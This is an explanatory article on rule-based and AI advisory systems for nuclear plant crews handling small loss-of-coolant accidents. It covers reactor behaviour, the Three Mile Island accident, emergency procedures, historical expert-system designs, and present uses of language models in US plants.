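# Expert systems that advise nuclear plant operators during a small loss-of-coolant accident

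## The small loss-of-coolant accident, the crew and the expert system

A small loss-of-coolant accident (small LOCA) is a leak from a nuclear reactor's cooling circuit, small enough that pressure falls slowly and the control-room crew's choices affect the outcome. An expert system is a computer program that applies explicit rules to facts to reach conclusions or give advice. Engineers in Idaho described an early one, named REACTOR, in 1982, and designers have since built others to help crews handle reactor accidents, including small LOCAs. The program reads plant data, diagnoses the problem and recommends a procedure or an action, while the crew continues to operate the controls.

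Researchers took up small leaks because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The trained crew there had readings that pointed to a leak, but they trusted a different reading and cut back the emergency cooling water.

### The pressurized water reactor

Most of the world's nuclear plants are pressurized water reactors (PWRs). They keep the water around the fuel at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so it stays liquid near 600°F (315°C). Two separate circuits carry the heat away. In the primary circuit, pumps drive water through the reactor core, where it picks up heat, and then through the tubes of a steam generator. In the secondary circuit, water on the outside of those tubes boils, and the steam drives a turbine, condenses and returns. The *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text, puts the flow through each primary pump at roughly 100,000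 gallons a minute.

A reactor trip, the rapid shutdown of the reactor, ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments that fission leaves in the fuel keep producing heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at about 5 or 6 percent of full power, or some 150 megawatts in a plant that makes 2,700 megawatts of heat. It shrinks over hours and days, but it will damage the fuel if nothing carries it away. The steam generators usually remove it. Auxiliary feedwater pumps supply them with water, the water boils, and the steam goes to the condenser or straight into the air.

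A single tank, the pressurizer, controls the pressure in the primary circuit. A pipe called the surge line connects it to the rest of the circuit. The pressurizer holds water in its lower part and steam in its upper part, and during normal operation no other part of the circuit contains a body of steam. Electric heaters raise the pressure by boiling some of the water, and a spray of cooler water lowers it by condensing some of the steam. If the pressure keeps climbing, relief valves on the pressurizer open and let steam out.

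When the primary circuit leaks, safety injection supplies it with emergency water. The equipment works in stages, each of which operates only below a certain pressure. High-pressure pumps serve small breaks, during which the circuit stays at relatively high pressure. Accumulators are tanks of water under compressed nitrogen that empty into the circuit without electricity once the circuit's pressure has dropped far enough. Low-pressure pumps deliver the large flows needed for a large break. When the storage tank that feeds the pumps is empty, the low-pressure pumps can recirculate spilled water from the bottom of the containment building.

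### Small leaks and large ones

The *US-APWR Design Control Document*, the safety case for a Mitsubishi reactor, describes how the primary circuit empties and depressurizes quickly in a large break. The low pressure helps in one respect, because it allows the accumulators and the low-pressure pumps to inject coolant. Automatic systems do most of the early work, and the crew has little time to act.

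American safety analyses have set the boundary between small and large LOCAs at an opening of about one square foot. A leak counts as a small LOCA once the ordinary makeup pumps can no longer match it. The source may be a cracked pipe, a failed pump seal or a valve that does not close. The first phase is still fairly quick. In an account in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor trips when primary pressure drops to about 1,860 pounds per square inch (psi), and pressure then keeps falling until it triggers a safety injection signal. Meanwhile, secondary pressure climbs to about 1,100 psi and the steam generators' safety valves open.

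The primary pressure then falls more slowly, because a small hole cannot carry off all the decay heat. The rest has to leave through the steam generators, which requires the primary water to be hotter than the secondary water. At 1,100 psi the secondary water boils at about 556°F, so the primary water must stay somewhat hotter than that. If the primary water is boiling too, its pressure must be somewhat above 1,100 psi, and it can stay there for a long time. Accumulators typically hold their water at around 600 psi, so they cannot inject water at this pressure, and neither can the low-pressure pumps. Until the pressure falls further, the core depends on the high-pressure pumps.

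This leaves the crew with decisions such as whether to keep the high-pressure pumps running at full flow and whether to cool the plant down on purpose by releasing more steam from the steam generators. Releasing steam lowers the pressure and temperature on the secondary side, which cools the primary circuit and brings its pressure down towards the level at which the accumulators inject. A report published by the NRC (2013) covers experiments in which all high-pressure injection failed during a small break and nobody began an early cooldown. Avoiding a core meltdown then required a manual cooldown through the steam generators, using equipment that had been available throughout.

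The primary coolant pumps keep water moving through the hot core, but running them during the accident can also increase the loss of water. NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Advanced Manual* reports calculations for a plant with three cooling loops and a three-inch hole in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return water to the reactor. If the pumps stop when the reactor trips, the water drains to the height of the hole after about 575 seconds. After that, mostly steam escapes, which carries off far less mass. If the pumps keep running, they continue to push liquid to the hole, and the circuit loses much more water.

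The fuel stays cool in that second case as long as the pumps force a mixture of steam and water through the core. Stopping them late is dangerous because the steam and water then separate, the level in the reactor vessel drops fast, and part of the fuel may be left uncovered. For the three-inch hole, stopping the pumps between 575 and 650 seconds takes the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel above the regulatory limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). For a two-inch hole, the same happens if the pumps stop after 2,000 seconds. Keeping the pumps running throughout would also be safe, but nobody can guarantee it, because a loss of outside power could stop them at a dangerous moment. The safe course is therefore to stop them early, while there is still plenty of water in the circuit.

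This is difficult for a crew because they must switch off equipment that appears to be helping, and they must do it within minutes, when they may not yet have identified the accident.

### Why the water level misleads

In normal operation, the pressurizer level is a good measure of how much water the primary circuit holds, because the rest of the circuit is full and any gain or loss of water changes the level. Operators see this work every day. During a small leak, the level can fail completely as a measure of the water in the circuit, for two separate reasons.

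If the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, steam escapes from the space above the water. Pressure there drops, and water from the rest of the circuit moves up the surge line towards the opening, so the pressurizer fills while the circuit loses water through the leak.

The other reason the pressurizer level rises is that steam forms around the fuel. As pressure falls, so does the boiling point, and eventually water in the hottest parts of the circuit boils. In the pressurizer, according to the NRC training text, steam takes up about six times the space of the same mass of water, and the ratio grows as pressure falls. A cubic metre of water that boils near the core therefore displaces about five cubic metres of liquid, much of which flows through the open surge line into the pressurizer.

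A falling pressurizer level is a good sign of a leak when the hole is in a cold leg, because such a hole usually drains the pressurizer. But a crew that waits for the level to fall before it believes there is a leak will recognize most holes but miss a relief valve that sticks open.

The better guide is the subcooling margin, which is how far the primary water is below its boiling temperature at the current pressure:

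subcooling margin = (boiling temperature at the measured pressure) − (measured water temperature)

At 2,250 psi water boils at about 653°F, so water leaving the core at 600°F has a margin of 53°F. If the pressure drops to 1,500 psi, the boiling point falls to about 596°F and water at 600°F has no margin. A crew watching only the temperature would see nothing wrong, because it hasn't changed. Detecting the danger requires using a steam table to compare the temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure. A computer can do this easily, but it is an added burden for an operator surrounded by alarms.

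The subcooling margin gives early warning of trouble, but it does not identify the accident or measure how severe it has become. Once the water boils, the margin stays at zero whether the circuit is nine-tenths full or half empty. The NRC manual on Westinghouse plants lists subcooling as one of three candidate signals for stopping the coolant pumps, along with primary pressure and primary pressure relative to steam generator pressure. A good signal must identify the small LOCAs in which the pumps must stop, but it should leave them running in most other accidents, such as a broken steam generator tube, where they make the crew's job easier. Which signal does this best depends on the plant and the error in its instruments.

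### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania is the standard example of a small LOCA that a crew did not recognize. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* is the official short account. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020) gives a timeline to the second, based on the investigations that followed the accident.

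The accident began at about four in the morning with a fault on the secondary side. The main feedwater pumps stopped and the turbine tripped. Auxiliary feedwater pumps started as designed, but someone had left valves closed in their lines, so none of their water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. With less heat leaving the primary circuit, its pressure rose. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened seven seconds into the timeline, and the reactor tripped four seconds later.

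So far the upset was manageable. Pressure fell, as it should after a trip, and passed the point at which the relief valve should have closed, but the valve stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light didn't detect the valve's position. It showed only that the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that works it, no longer had power, which meant the valve had been commanded to close. The crew thought the valve was shut while coolant poured out through it.

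At about two minutes, low pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps. The pressurizer level rose off the top of the scale. Operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a circuit without a cushion of steam is very hard to control. So at four minutes and 39 seconds they throttled the injection, but the level kept rising.

The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge that would have shown the staff their mistake directly. The vessel was always full in normal running, so nobody had seen a need for one. The staff assumed that enough water in the pressurizer meant enough water over the core.

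Over the next hour the coolant pumps began to vibrate as pressure fell. According to the timeline, the crew stopped the pumps of one loop after 73 minutes and those of the other after about 100. With no forced flow and little injection, the water level in the vessel dropped and the core overheated. At 142 minutes the operators closed a second valve, in line with the stuck one, which ended the leak. They later turned injection back up and refilled the circuit. By then part of the core had melted. The releases outside the plant were small. The NRC puts the average dose to the roughly two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

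The late loss of the pumps looks a lot like the bad case in the Westinghouse calculations. The mechanism was the same in both. Running pumps had kept a thinning mixture of steam and water moving through the core, and stopping them let the steam and water separate. The times can't be compared, because Three Mile Island was a Babcock & Wilcox plant with a leak in a different place.

The NRC attributes the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors. Hanna and colleagues treat it mainly as a case of human error and human reasoning, and they point to evidence that the operators missed. One of the many alarms was for high water in the containment sump, which suggested a leak, and the pressure and temperature together meant that the coolant was boiling. But the operators followed their training when they throttled injection, because the pressurizer seemed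 about to overflow. The mistake was in the rule they had been taught, which was sound when the circuit was full of water but dangerous once the water was boiling. Anyone who writes rules for an expert system can make the same mistake, and the system will then repeat it whenever it applies the rule.

### The crew and its procedures

A typical American control-room crew today has a shift manager, who is responsible for the whole unit, and a control-room supervisor, who reads the procedure aloud and directs the work. One operator at the panels handles the reactor and primary circuit, and another handles the steam generators, turbine and electrical systems. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added a shift technical advisor, an engineer who monitors the overall state of the plant but does not operate the controls. Titles and crew sizes vary between plants and countries. An expert system therefore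 advises a crew that already divides up the work of reading procedures, operating controls and checking the plant's state.

The crew follows an emergency operating procedure, the written and approved steps for the time after a reactor trip or safety injection. For *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures*, Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay (1981) studied small-LOCA procedures from nine American plants for the NRC, just after the accident. Some had more than 100 steps, and the controls they called for were scattered over three large panels. Once assigned to a plant, a typical operator seldom practised any one emergency procedure more than once a year.

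These procedures were event-based, so the crew had to identify the accident before they could find the procedure for it. An alarm alerted the operator, who then had to remember which procedure it called for. Fuchs and colleagues began their list of possible errors with failing to notice the signal, assuming that there is no emergency, and going to the wrong procedure. They blamed the last two on what the operator remembered, and recommended that procedure writers define each link between signal and procedure and that trainers drill it until it was reliable.

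Drilling helps when an operator forgets a link. It would have helped much less at Three Mile Island, where the crew did not think there was a leak and so had no reason to use the leak procedure, however well they had drilled it. Better layout and clearer sentences, which make up most of the 1981 recommendations, have the same limit.

The industry's main response was to switch to symptom-based procedures, which direct the crew by plant readings and the state of a few safety functions, such as whether the core is being cooled and whether its heat can be removed from the plant. The crew need not know what broke. If the subcooling margin is lost, the procedure calls for injection, whatever the cause. In the scheme that Westinghouse plants adopted during the 1980s, someone also checks six safety functions at intervals, in a fixed order of priority, while the rest of the crew works through the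 main procedure. Because these checks do not depend on the crew's diagnosis, they have a good chance of revealing a wrong one.

The change to symptom-based procedures was never total. Westinghouse crews still go through diagnostic steps early on and branch to separate procedures for a leak into the containment and for a broken steam generator tube, since the best recovery differs. But a mistaken diagnosis no longer determines everything the crew does next. A drawback of symptom-based procedures is that they require more reading and comparing. Fuchs and colleagues had already listed poor presentation of decisions that depended on several variables at once among the faults of the older procedures. Repeatedly comparing several readings against several limits is tedious for people under stress, and it looks like the easiest part of the work to give to a program.

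### Facts, rules and an inference engine

An expert system separates its rules from the code that applies them, while an ordinary program mixes the two. The rule base, or knowledge base, stores if-then rules that a plant engineer can read and can change without altering the inference engine. The inference engine decides which rules apply and draws their conclusions. The system also needs facts, and in a control room most of them come from instruments.

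Take the question of when to stop the coolant pumps. According to the NRC manual, Westinghouse emergency procedures set two conditions: a chosen plant reading has reached its limit, and at least one high-pressure injection pump is running and able to deliver water. The second condition is there because, with no injection, running pumps can keep the core cool while the crew brings pressure down far enough for the accumulators. A toy version, with subcooling as the chosen reading and an invented limit of 25°F, needs three rules:

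1. IF the subcooling margin is below 25°F, THEN the primary water is close to boiling.
2. IF a high-pressure injection pump is running AND its water is flowing into the primary circuit, THEN safety injection is working.
3. IF the primary water is close to boiling AND safety injection is working, THEN advise the crew to stop the coolant pumps.

Suppose the pressure is 1,300 psi, the water is at 570°F, one injection pump is running and its flow meter reads 400 gallons a minute. Water at 1,300 psi boils at about 577°F, so the margin to boiling is about 7°F.

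In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold. The margin of 7°F satisfies rule 1, which adds the fact that the water is close to boiling. The facts about the pump and the flow meter satisfy rule 2, which adds another fact. Those two new facts satisfy rule 3, and the advice appears on the screen. Forward chaining suits a program that monitors a stream of plant data because the advice appears without anyone asking for it.

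Backward chaining works in the opposite direction, starting from a question such as whether the crew should stop the pumps. Only rule 3 can conclude that they should, so the engine next checks that rule's two conditions. To do so, it uses rules 1 and 2, which depend on the instrument readings. If the flow meter has failed, the engine cannot determine whether water is flowing, but an operator may be able to find out from another instrument. Backward chaining is well suited to testing a suspicion, and it avoids working through irrelevant rules.

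Even with only three rules, the failed flow meter makes the program's output ambiguous. With forward chaining alone, rules 2 and 3 never apply, and the screen stays blank. If injection has really stopped, a blank screen is correct, because the pumps should keep running. If only the meter has failed, the crew may leave the pumps running into the period when stopping them does the most damage. The screen looks the same in both cases unless the program also displays which conditions it could not establish.

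The rule itself may also be wrong. Shortly after Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered plants to keep at least one coolant pump running during such accidents. Industry analysts then found conditions in which this would make a small LOCA worse, and the NRC directed crews to stop the pumps on signs of a small LOCA. By 1983 it had settled on its present position, that the pumps should be off in some accidents and on in others, and it left each plant to work out its own criterion for stopping them. An expert system that correctly applied the first order would have given advice that the NRC soon withdrew.

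The program of Hanna and colleagues is a modern example of a larger rule base. It describes the Three Mile Island plant through 22 components, 16 changing variables, a steam table for working out when water boils, and rules for how the plant behaves. It is written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that looks for whole sets of conclusions consistent with the rules, and it can trace a conclusion back to the facts and assumptions behind it. Hanna and colleagues used it to explain the 1979 accident, but they had drawn the rules from official and industry reports on that accident, and nine of the variables can only be on or off because data were lacking. Their work is therefore good evidence that rules can express such an accident, but rather weak evidence that a program written beforehand would have caught it.

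A rule in the language may include a condition of the form "and there is no reason to believe that X", which holds whenever the program cannot derive X from the information it has. This is convenient because nobody can list everything that is not the case, but such conditions need care in a control room. Suppose a rule treats a relief valve as closed whenever the program cannot derive that it is open. Given only the panel light from 1979, the program would have reached the crew's mistaken conclusion that the valve was closed.

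## Deciding what the system should do and how it should reason

Before anyone writes rules, the designer has to decide which part of the crew's work the program will take on and how it will get from plant readings to a conclusion. The first choice probably matters more for safety, because it determines what mistakes the program can make and who has a chance to catch them.

### The possible jobs

*Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), a proposal from Idaho National Laboratory, lists the help a program could give with detecting, validating, diagnosing and mitigating a fault, monitoring the plant, and recovering. One of its examples is a small leak in the cooling system, which operators may not notice until a reading crosses a threshold. For a small LOCA, a designer can sort this help into five jobs.

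Signal validation is the most modest task for these systems. The program checks whether an instrument reading is credible, so it needs a model of how the readings are physically related. At Three Mile Island, such a program could have compared the relief valve's panel light with the falling pressure and the water in the sump, and marked the light as doubtful. The crew would still have had to work out what was wrong and what to do.

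To diagnose an accident, the program needs a description of every accident it may have to identify, and instruments that can tell those accidents apart. The crew still chooses the response, but the diagnosis affects everything they do next, as it did under the old event-based procedures, so someone has to keep checking it against new readings.

A program that selects and tracks procedures needs every reading the procedures refer to and a record of the steps the crew has completed. This job is attractive in practice because experts have already reviewed the procedures and the program adds no advice of its own. The crew still carries out the actions and makes the harder judgment of whether the procedure suits what is happening.

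Recommending a response goes further, because the program may have to find an alternative when the usual equipment has failed. It needs information on which equipment works and what that equipment can do at the present pressure, and ideally a prediction of what will happen afterwards. The crew formally makes the decision, but with only minutes to act, they may have little basis for rejecting the advice.

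If the program also carries out the response, that last check disappears. *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Uhrig, 1989) distinguishes monitoring systems, which compare readings with expected values and notify the operator of a discrepancy, from control systems, which act on the discrepancy, for example by opening a valve. Plants already use fixed logic, without an expert system, to trip the reactor and start safety injection. That logic is simple enough to test thoroughly, and it works without identifying the accident. Stopping the coolant pumps is harder to automate because it is the right action in some accidents but not in others.

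Automatic control is advancing in other parts of reactor operation. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. Adjusting the power of a university reactor is very different from managing a leak in a commercial one, where the program would have to act on instrument readings that may be misleading.

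Designers have mostly limited expert systems for emergencies to giving advice. *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), the report of a 1988 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting, rules out expert systems that fully replace people or have authority over them. The Idaho proposal, a generation later, takes much the same position, with systems that advise operators but leave them in control.

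A working group at the IAEA meeting also compared candidate projects by scoring each from 0 to 4 on ten criteria. Five concerned benefits: less risk, operating savings, capital savings, usefulness for other problems and political effect. The other five concerned whether anyone could build the system now: the state of the knowledge, the software, the hardware, the development cost and how easily another utility could reuse the program. The group doubled the risk reduction score before adding up all ten, for a maximum total of 44.

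The ten points are a useful checklist, but the total score is a poor guide to choosing an emergency aid. A project that did nothing for safety could still score 36. The group itself called the exercise subjective. A designer would do better to set a minimum for risk reduction and rank only the candidates that meet it.

### Five designs and how far they got

*REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) described a program under development at EG&G Idaho that combined two strategies for diagnosis. In the event-oriented strategy, the program tries to match the pattern of readings to a known accident. In the function-oriented strategy, it checks whether any safety functions are threatened, as symptom-based procedures do. If the readings match a small LOCA, the program can use what engineers know about small LOCAs, including when to stop the coolant pumps. If they match nothing, or match the wrong accident, the program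 can still detect the loss of a safety function.

Nelson also introduced the response tree, a diagram of alternative ways to maintain one safety function. In a simple tree for keeping the core covered with water, one branch would run from the storage tank through the high-pressure pumps. Another would use the steam generators to lower the pressure until the accumulators inject, with the low-pressure pumps taking over later. Each branch lists the pumps, valves and power supplies it needs. When a pump fails, the program eliminates every branch that depends on it and recommends the best one left.

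The program can do this without knowing where the leak is. In the NRC's experiments with no high-pressure injection, a tree like this one would have directed the crew to the manual cooldown if its designer had included that branch. A harder problem is that safety functions interact. Running the coolant pumps helps cool the core but speeds up the loss of water, and a tree for core cooling alone would not show that effect.

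The NRC later sponsored an evaluation of response trees as a computer aid with colour displays. *Response trees and expert systems for nuclear reactor operations* describes this evaluation and surveys other nuclear expert systems. Experiments with operators followed. Both REACTOR and the response-tree aid seem to have remained research systems.

DISKET, from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, concentrates on diagnosis. According to Uhrig, its knowledge base stores "fingerprints", symbolic descriptions of how important readings change during a disturbance. For a hole in a cold leg, the fingerprint might be that primary pressure and pressurizer level both fall. For a stuck-open relief valve, it might be that pressure falls while the level rises. A broken steam generator tube would add radioactivity on the secondary side. Describing the change over time helps with slow leaks, because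 a reading may look normal at any one moment even when its trend is abnormal.

An accident that nobody has described has no known pattern to match, and two faults together may produce a pattern that matches neither. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a trial in spring 1991 in which operators used DISKET on a simulator of a whole PWR at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. DISKET appears to have been used only on simulators.

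A simpler diagnostic program, Diagnosis of Multiple Alarms, did reach working control rooms. By 1989 Du Pont had used it for several years at the Savannah River production reactors in South Carolina. According to Uhrig, it read 235 alarms, matched combinations of them against logic trees, and displayed a diagnosis with the procedure to follow. A more urgent diagnosis automatically replaced the one on the screen. Alarms are either on or off, so their patterns are much easier to write down than DISKET's fingerprints, but a program that reads only alarms cannot diagnose anything until a reading crosses its alarm limit.

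The Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS) expressed emergency procedures as about 250 rules. It could evaluate the rules in less than a second, needed no input from the operators, and could explain its conclusions to them. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American utilities, developed it with General Electric and Taiwan Power. In 1989 it was being tested at Kuosheng, a Taiwanese plant with boiling water reactors, in which water boils around the fuel and the steam drives the turbine directly.

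*Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)* covers a later version with 601 rules and 380 inputs that update every eight seconds. The system suggests which procedures seem appropriate and tracks the steps operators take. Eight seconds is fast enough for a slow leak. In the Westinghouse calculation for a three-inch hole, a program with that update rate would receive about 70 sets of readings before the water drained to the height of the hole. The lack of operator input is a more serious limit. A program that relies on plant data alone can detect only steps that change a reading, so it may miss a telephone call or a visual check.

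EOPTS came closer to being used in a working control room than REACTOR or DISKET. At Kuosheng it ran on the same computer as the plant's safety display, and Orvis, Cain and Yau (1988) describe tests with crews on plant simulators. But the EPRI report recommends it as a training tool and explains how a utility could verify a version for its own plant. This is evidence that EOPTS was given a serious trial, but not that crews came to rely on it in emergencies.

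*Development of the On-Line Operator Aid System OASYS* (Chang, Kang and colleagues, 1995) describes a Korean system intended to cover most of the jobs with four modules. One module validates signals and another monitors the plant, and together they help operators keep it able to withstand a fault. A third filters alarms and diagnoses abnormal events until the reactor trips. After the trip, the fourth tracks procedures and guides the crew towards a safe shutdown. The system uses rules to classify events and track procedures. It also uses fuzzy logic, which handles vague terms such as "rising slowly", to help with alarms and with loosely worded criteria in the procedures.

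This division suits small leaks fairly well. The diagnostic module may have time to find a very small leak before the reactor trips. After the trip, the crew has guidance that follows its approved procedures and depends less on a correct diagnosis. By 1995 the developers had installed OASYS on a full-scope simulator and planned to put it in the control room of Young Gwang unit 1 after enough validation. Work of this kind is still at an early stage in Korea. Kang, Koo and Lee (2025) presented another prototype in *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Prototype Dynamic Emergency Operating Procedure System*.

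COMPRO, a computerized procedure system from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, entered service at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, which has two PWRs. The plant used it for simulator training from 1997, and the Swiss regulator approved it for the main control room in 2000. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, Beznau was the first nuclear plant to implement it fully for emergency procedures. COMPRO checks plant data against the current step, identifies the recommended course of action and monitors for conditions that a crew using a paper procedure would have to remember. It moves to the next step only when the user tells it to.

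Beznau changed how its crew works to use COMPRO. After a trip, the shift supervisor goes through the opening emergency procedure alone at the computer, while the other operators watch the plant through the alarm system and conventional instruments. Each procedure has fewer than ten "key steps" at which the crew compares COMPRO's result with those instruments. The plant chose steps that are critical or lead to a different procedure, as long as conventional instruments can confirm them. If the two disagree, the crew switches COMPRO off and continues on paper. The supervisor usually chooses an event-related procedure within five minutes, and within ten at most.

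An engineer on call, who usually arrives within 15 minutes, then decides independently which procedure fits and compares the answer with the supervisor's. This check is good at catching a computer fault or a mistaken branch, but less useful when an instrument gives a false reading to both COMPRO and the conventional panel. The engineer may also arrive too late for some decisions. In the three-inch-hole calculation, which is for a different plant, the period when stopping the coolant pumps is dangerous ends after about 11 minutes, so until then the key steps would be the only check. Modern Power Systems credits the whole arrangement with better awareness of the plant's state but gives no measurements.

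COMPRO does less reasoning of its own than the other four designs, which probably helped it get into the control room. The regulator had to assess a new way of presenting familiar procedures, and the crew could always return to paper. The plant's owner was modernizing the control room anyway, and developers of a research prototype could not count on that. The magazine reported that a Czech nuclear plant would use COMPRO for emergency procedures too.

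Few designs of the 1980s reached the control room. Uhrig cites a count of 287 expert systems in the power industry, but says that most of those in operation, particularly in the United States, worked outside the control room on tasks such as planning refuelling and advising on welding. American utilities seemed reluctant to let such programs interact with safety systems. The IAEA meeting identified about 40 nuclear applications and concluded that most countries were still building prototypes.

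### Methods of reasoning

All five designs rely on written rules or procedures. The advantage of rules is that an engineer can read them and the program can list the ones behind its advice. Their main weakness is the number of situations they have to cover. Even if each of the 380 inputs to EOPTS could take only two values, there would be more than 10^114 combinations, too many to test. IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) adds that rule systems can slow down as their knowledge grows and that large ones become hard to maintain. Faster computers have largely solved the speed problem, but maintenance is still difficult because every change to the plant or its procedures may affect rules written years earlier.

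Rules can also propose a diagnosis that a simulation then tests. *A Simulation-Based Expert System for Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics* (Hassberger and Lee, 1989) describes a prototype for the primary circuit of a PWR. The program uses rules to recognize patterns of known failures and propose one or more possible faults. It then simulates each fault with numerical models, adjusts key quantities in the models, and compares the results with plant data to choose among the faults.

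Suppose the suspected faults are a stuck-open relief valve and a hole in a cold leg. The program simulates both, varying the size of the opening. If the pressurizer is filling, no size of cold-leg hole is likely to reproduce the readings, while an open relief valve will. The program doesn't simulate faults that its rules never propose, but the crew at least has a warning if every suspected fault fits badly. Hassberger and Lee applied the prototype to data from Three Mile Island. Real plant data are better evidence than a made-up example, but this was the most thoroughly studied small LOCA, and they already knew the cause.

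A learned classifier uses no written rules. It adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of labelled examples, then applies the same calculation to new readings. *Recurrent neural network based decision support system* (Ayodeji and Liu, 2019) trained neural networks on simulated data from a Chinese PWR. The network took plant readings and produced one number for the size of the fault and another for its location. Training took 1.27 seconds, and the average correlation between the network's outputs and the correct values was 0.974.

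That figure comes from only six simulated cases: normal operation, four sizes of steam generator tube rupture and a seized coolant pump. The developers divided the time steps from these runs into training, validation and test sets, so good scores show that the network recognizes other moments from accidents it was trained on. They also tested a 40% rupture in one steam generator, but the training data included 30% and 60% ruptures in the same generator. A stuck relief valve would be a far harder test, because the network would still output a size and a location and could not indicate that the accident matched none of its training cases.

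Digital twins, computer models that follow a particular piece of equipment using its live data, can forecast the effect of an action. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, combined four of them. One estimates conditions that no instrument measures, such as the highest temperature in the fuel. Another lists the feasible control actions, a third forecasts the result of each, and the last ranks the actions. The twins are neural networks trained on runs of a detailed simulator. In a test on a simulated experimental reactor that had lost coolant flow, the system's recommendations kept the fuel below its temperature limit, as long as the accident resembled those in the training data.

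For other accidents, the system has a discrepancy checker that compares the plant's response to an action with what the twins predicted. If they differ too much, it alerts the operator and recommends a reactor trip. Most classifiers lack this sensible precaution. It does not carry over directly to a small LOCA because the reactor has usually tripped by the time the crew needs advice. A designer would need another safe default, such as sending the crew back to the safety-function checks in their ordinary procedures.

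Language models have general knowledge that nobody has to write down as rules. In *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the models work in pairs, with one proposing an answer and the other checking it. The pairs first classify the accident more precisely, then build an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Finally, they recommend operator actions. The program stores right and wrong answers from earlier cases and gives the models the most similar ones as examples. Its accuracy on new incidents, judged against experts' answers, was up to 100%.

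This is an impressive result for recommending actions, but the models received the name and a written description of the initiating accident, which the crew at Three Mile Island did not have. The researchers also used a simplified plant that they built with a video game toolkit. The demonstration does not show how well the same models would do with a stream of raw readings, one of which is false.

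The table compares the methods on the points that matter most to a designer. Most entries are general judgements about a method, and a well-designed system may do better.

| Method | A fault nobody anticipated | Explanation | Testing | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules that name faults miss it; rules about safety functions may still apply | The program can list the rules and readings it used | Engineers can read every rule but cannot try every combination | Under a second for 250 rules in EOPTS |
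| Simulation of suspected faults | A poor fit for every suspect gives a warning | The crew can compare predicted and measured readings | Engineers must test the plant models as well as the rules | Depends on the speed of the models and the number of suspects |
| Learned classifier | It may report the most similar known fault | Little, unless the designer adds a separate method | Easy to score on simulated accidents, hard to know which are missing | Almost immediate after training |
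| Digital twins | A discrepancy check can reveal it | The crew can see a forecast for each option | Engineers can test each twin, then the whole | Fast when learned models replace detailed simulation |
| Language model | General knowledge may help, with no guarantee | Fluent, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer | Small changes in wording can change the answer | Usually seconds, longer when several models take turns |

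Response time matters little in choosing between the methods, because a small LOCA gives the crew minutes to respond. It is much more important how a method performs in situations its knowledge doesn't cover, and whether an engineer can find its mistakes in advance. By those two criteria, there is still a strong case for using rules about safety functions, with simulation to check any diagnosis.

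A designer can also limit a language model to what it does best, which is putting findings into plain words. Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID compares live plant data with a digital twin of normal behaviour, and automated reasoning works out which fault could explain a mismatch. A language model then explains the result. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes a developer as saying that the structured reasoning restricts the language model's output to eliminate invented answers. The language model would have no part in choosing the fault, though it could still give an operator a misleading explanation of a correct diagnosis. In April 2025, a press report excerpted by Slashdot said that the tool had not yet reached a commercial nuclear plant.

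### What plants use language models for in 2026

American nuclear plants have adopted language models quickly, mainly for documents. In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had accepted (quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). "Operations" here means running the business. Plants produce large amounts of paperwork to show that they comply with regulations and to record how they dealt with each problem, and the new tools search it and help write more.

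The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry organizations, including EPRI, helped develop and validate it. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it started with two assistants. One answers questions in plain language from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other finds records of relevant past events at plants. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies in a six-month pilot.

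Atomic Canyon had installed an earlier system, announced in November 2024, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that the plant would, for the time being, use AI to comply with regulations. A competitor, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 American partners, and its tools help plants file paperwork and find out how others solved similar problems. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes a project by Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions to use AI to train operators and analyse what they do.

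None of these uses extends to emergency decisions in the control room. IEEE Spectrum says that people supervise both companies' language models, which are kept well away from plant operations. According to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says that AI will not make operating decisions in the short or long term, because of the regulation and risk involved.

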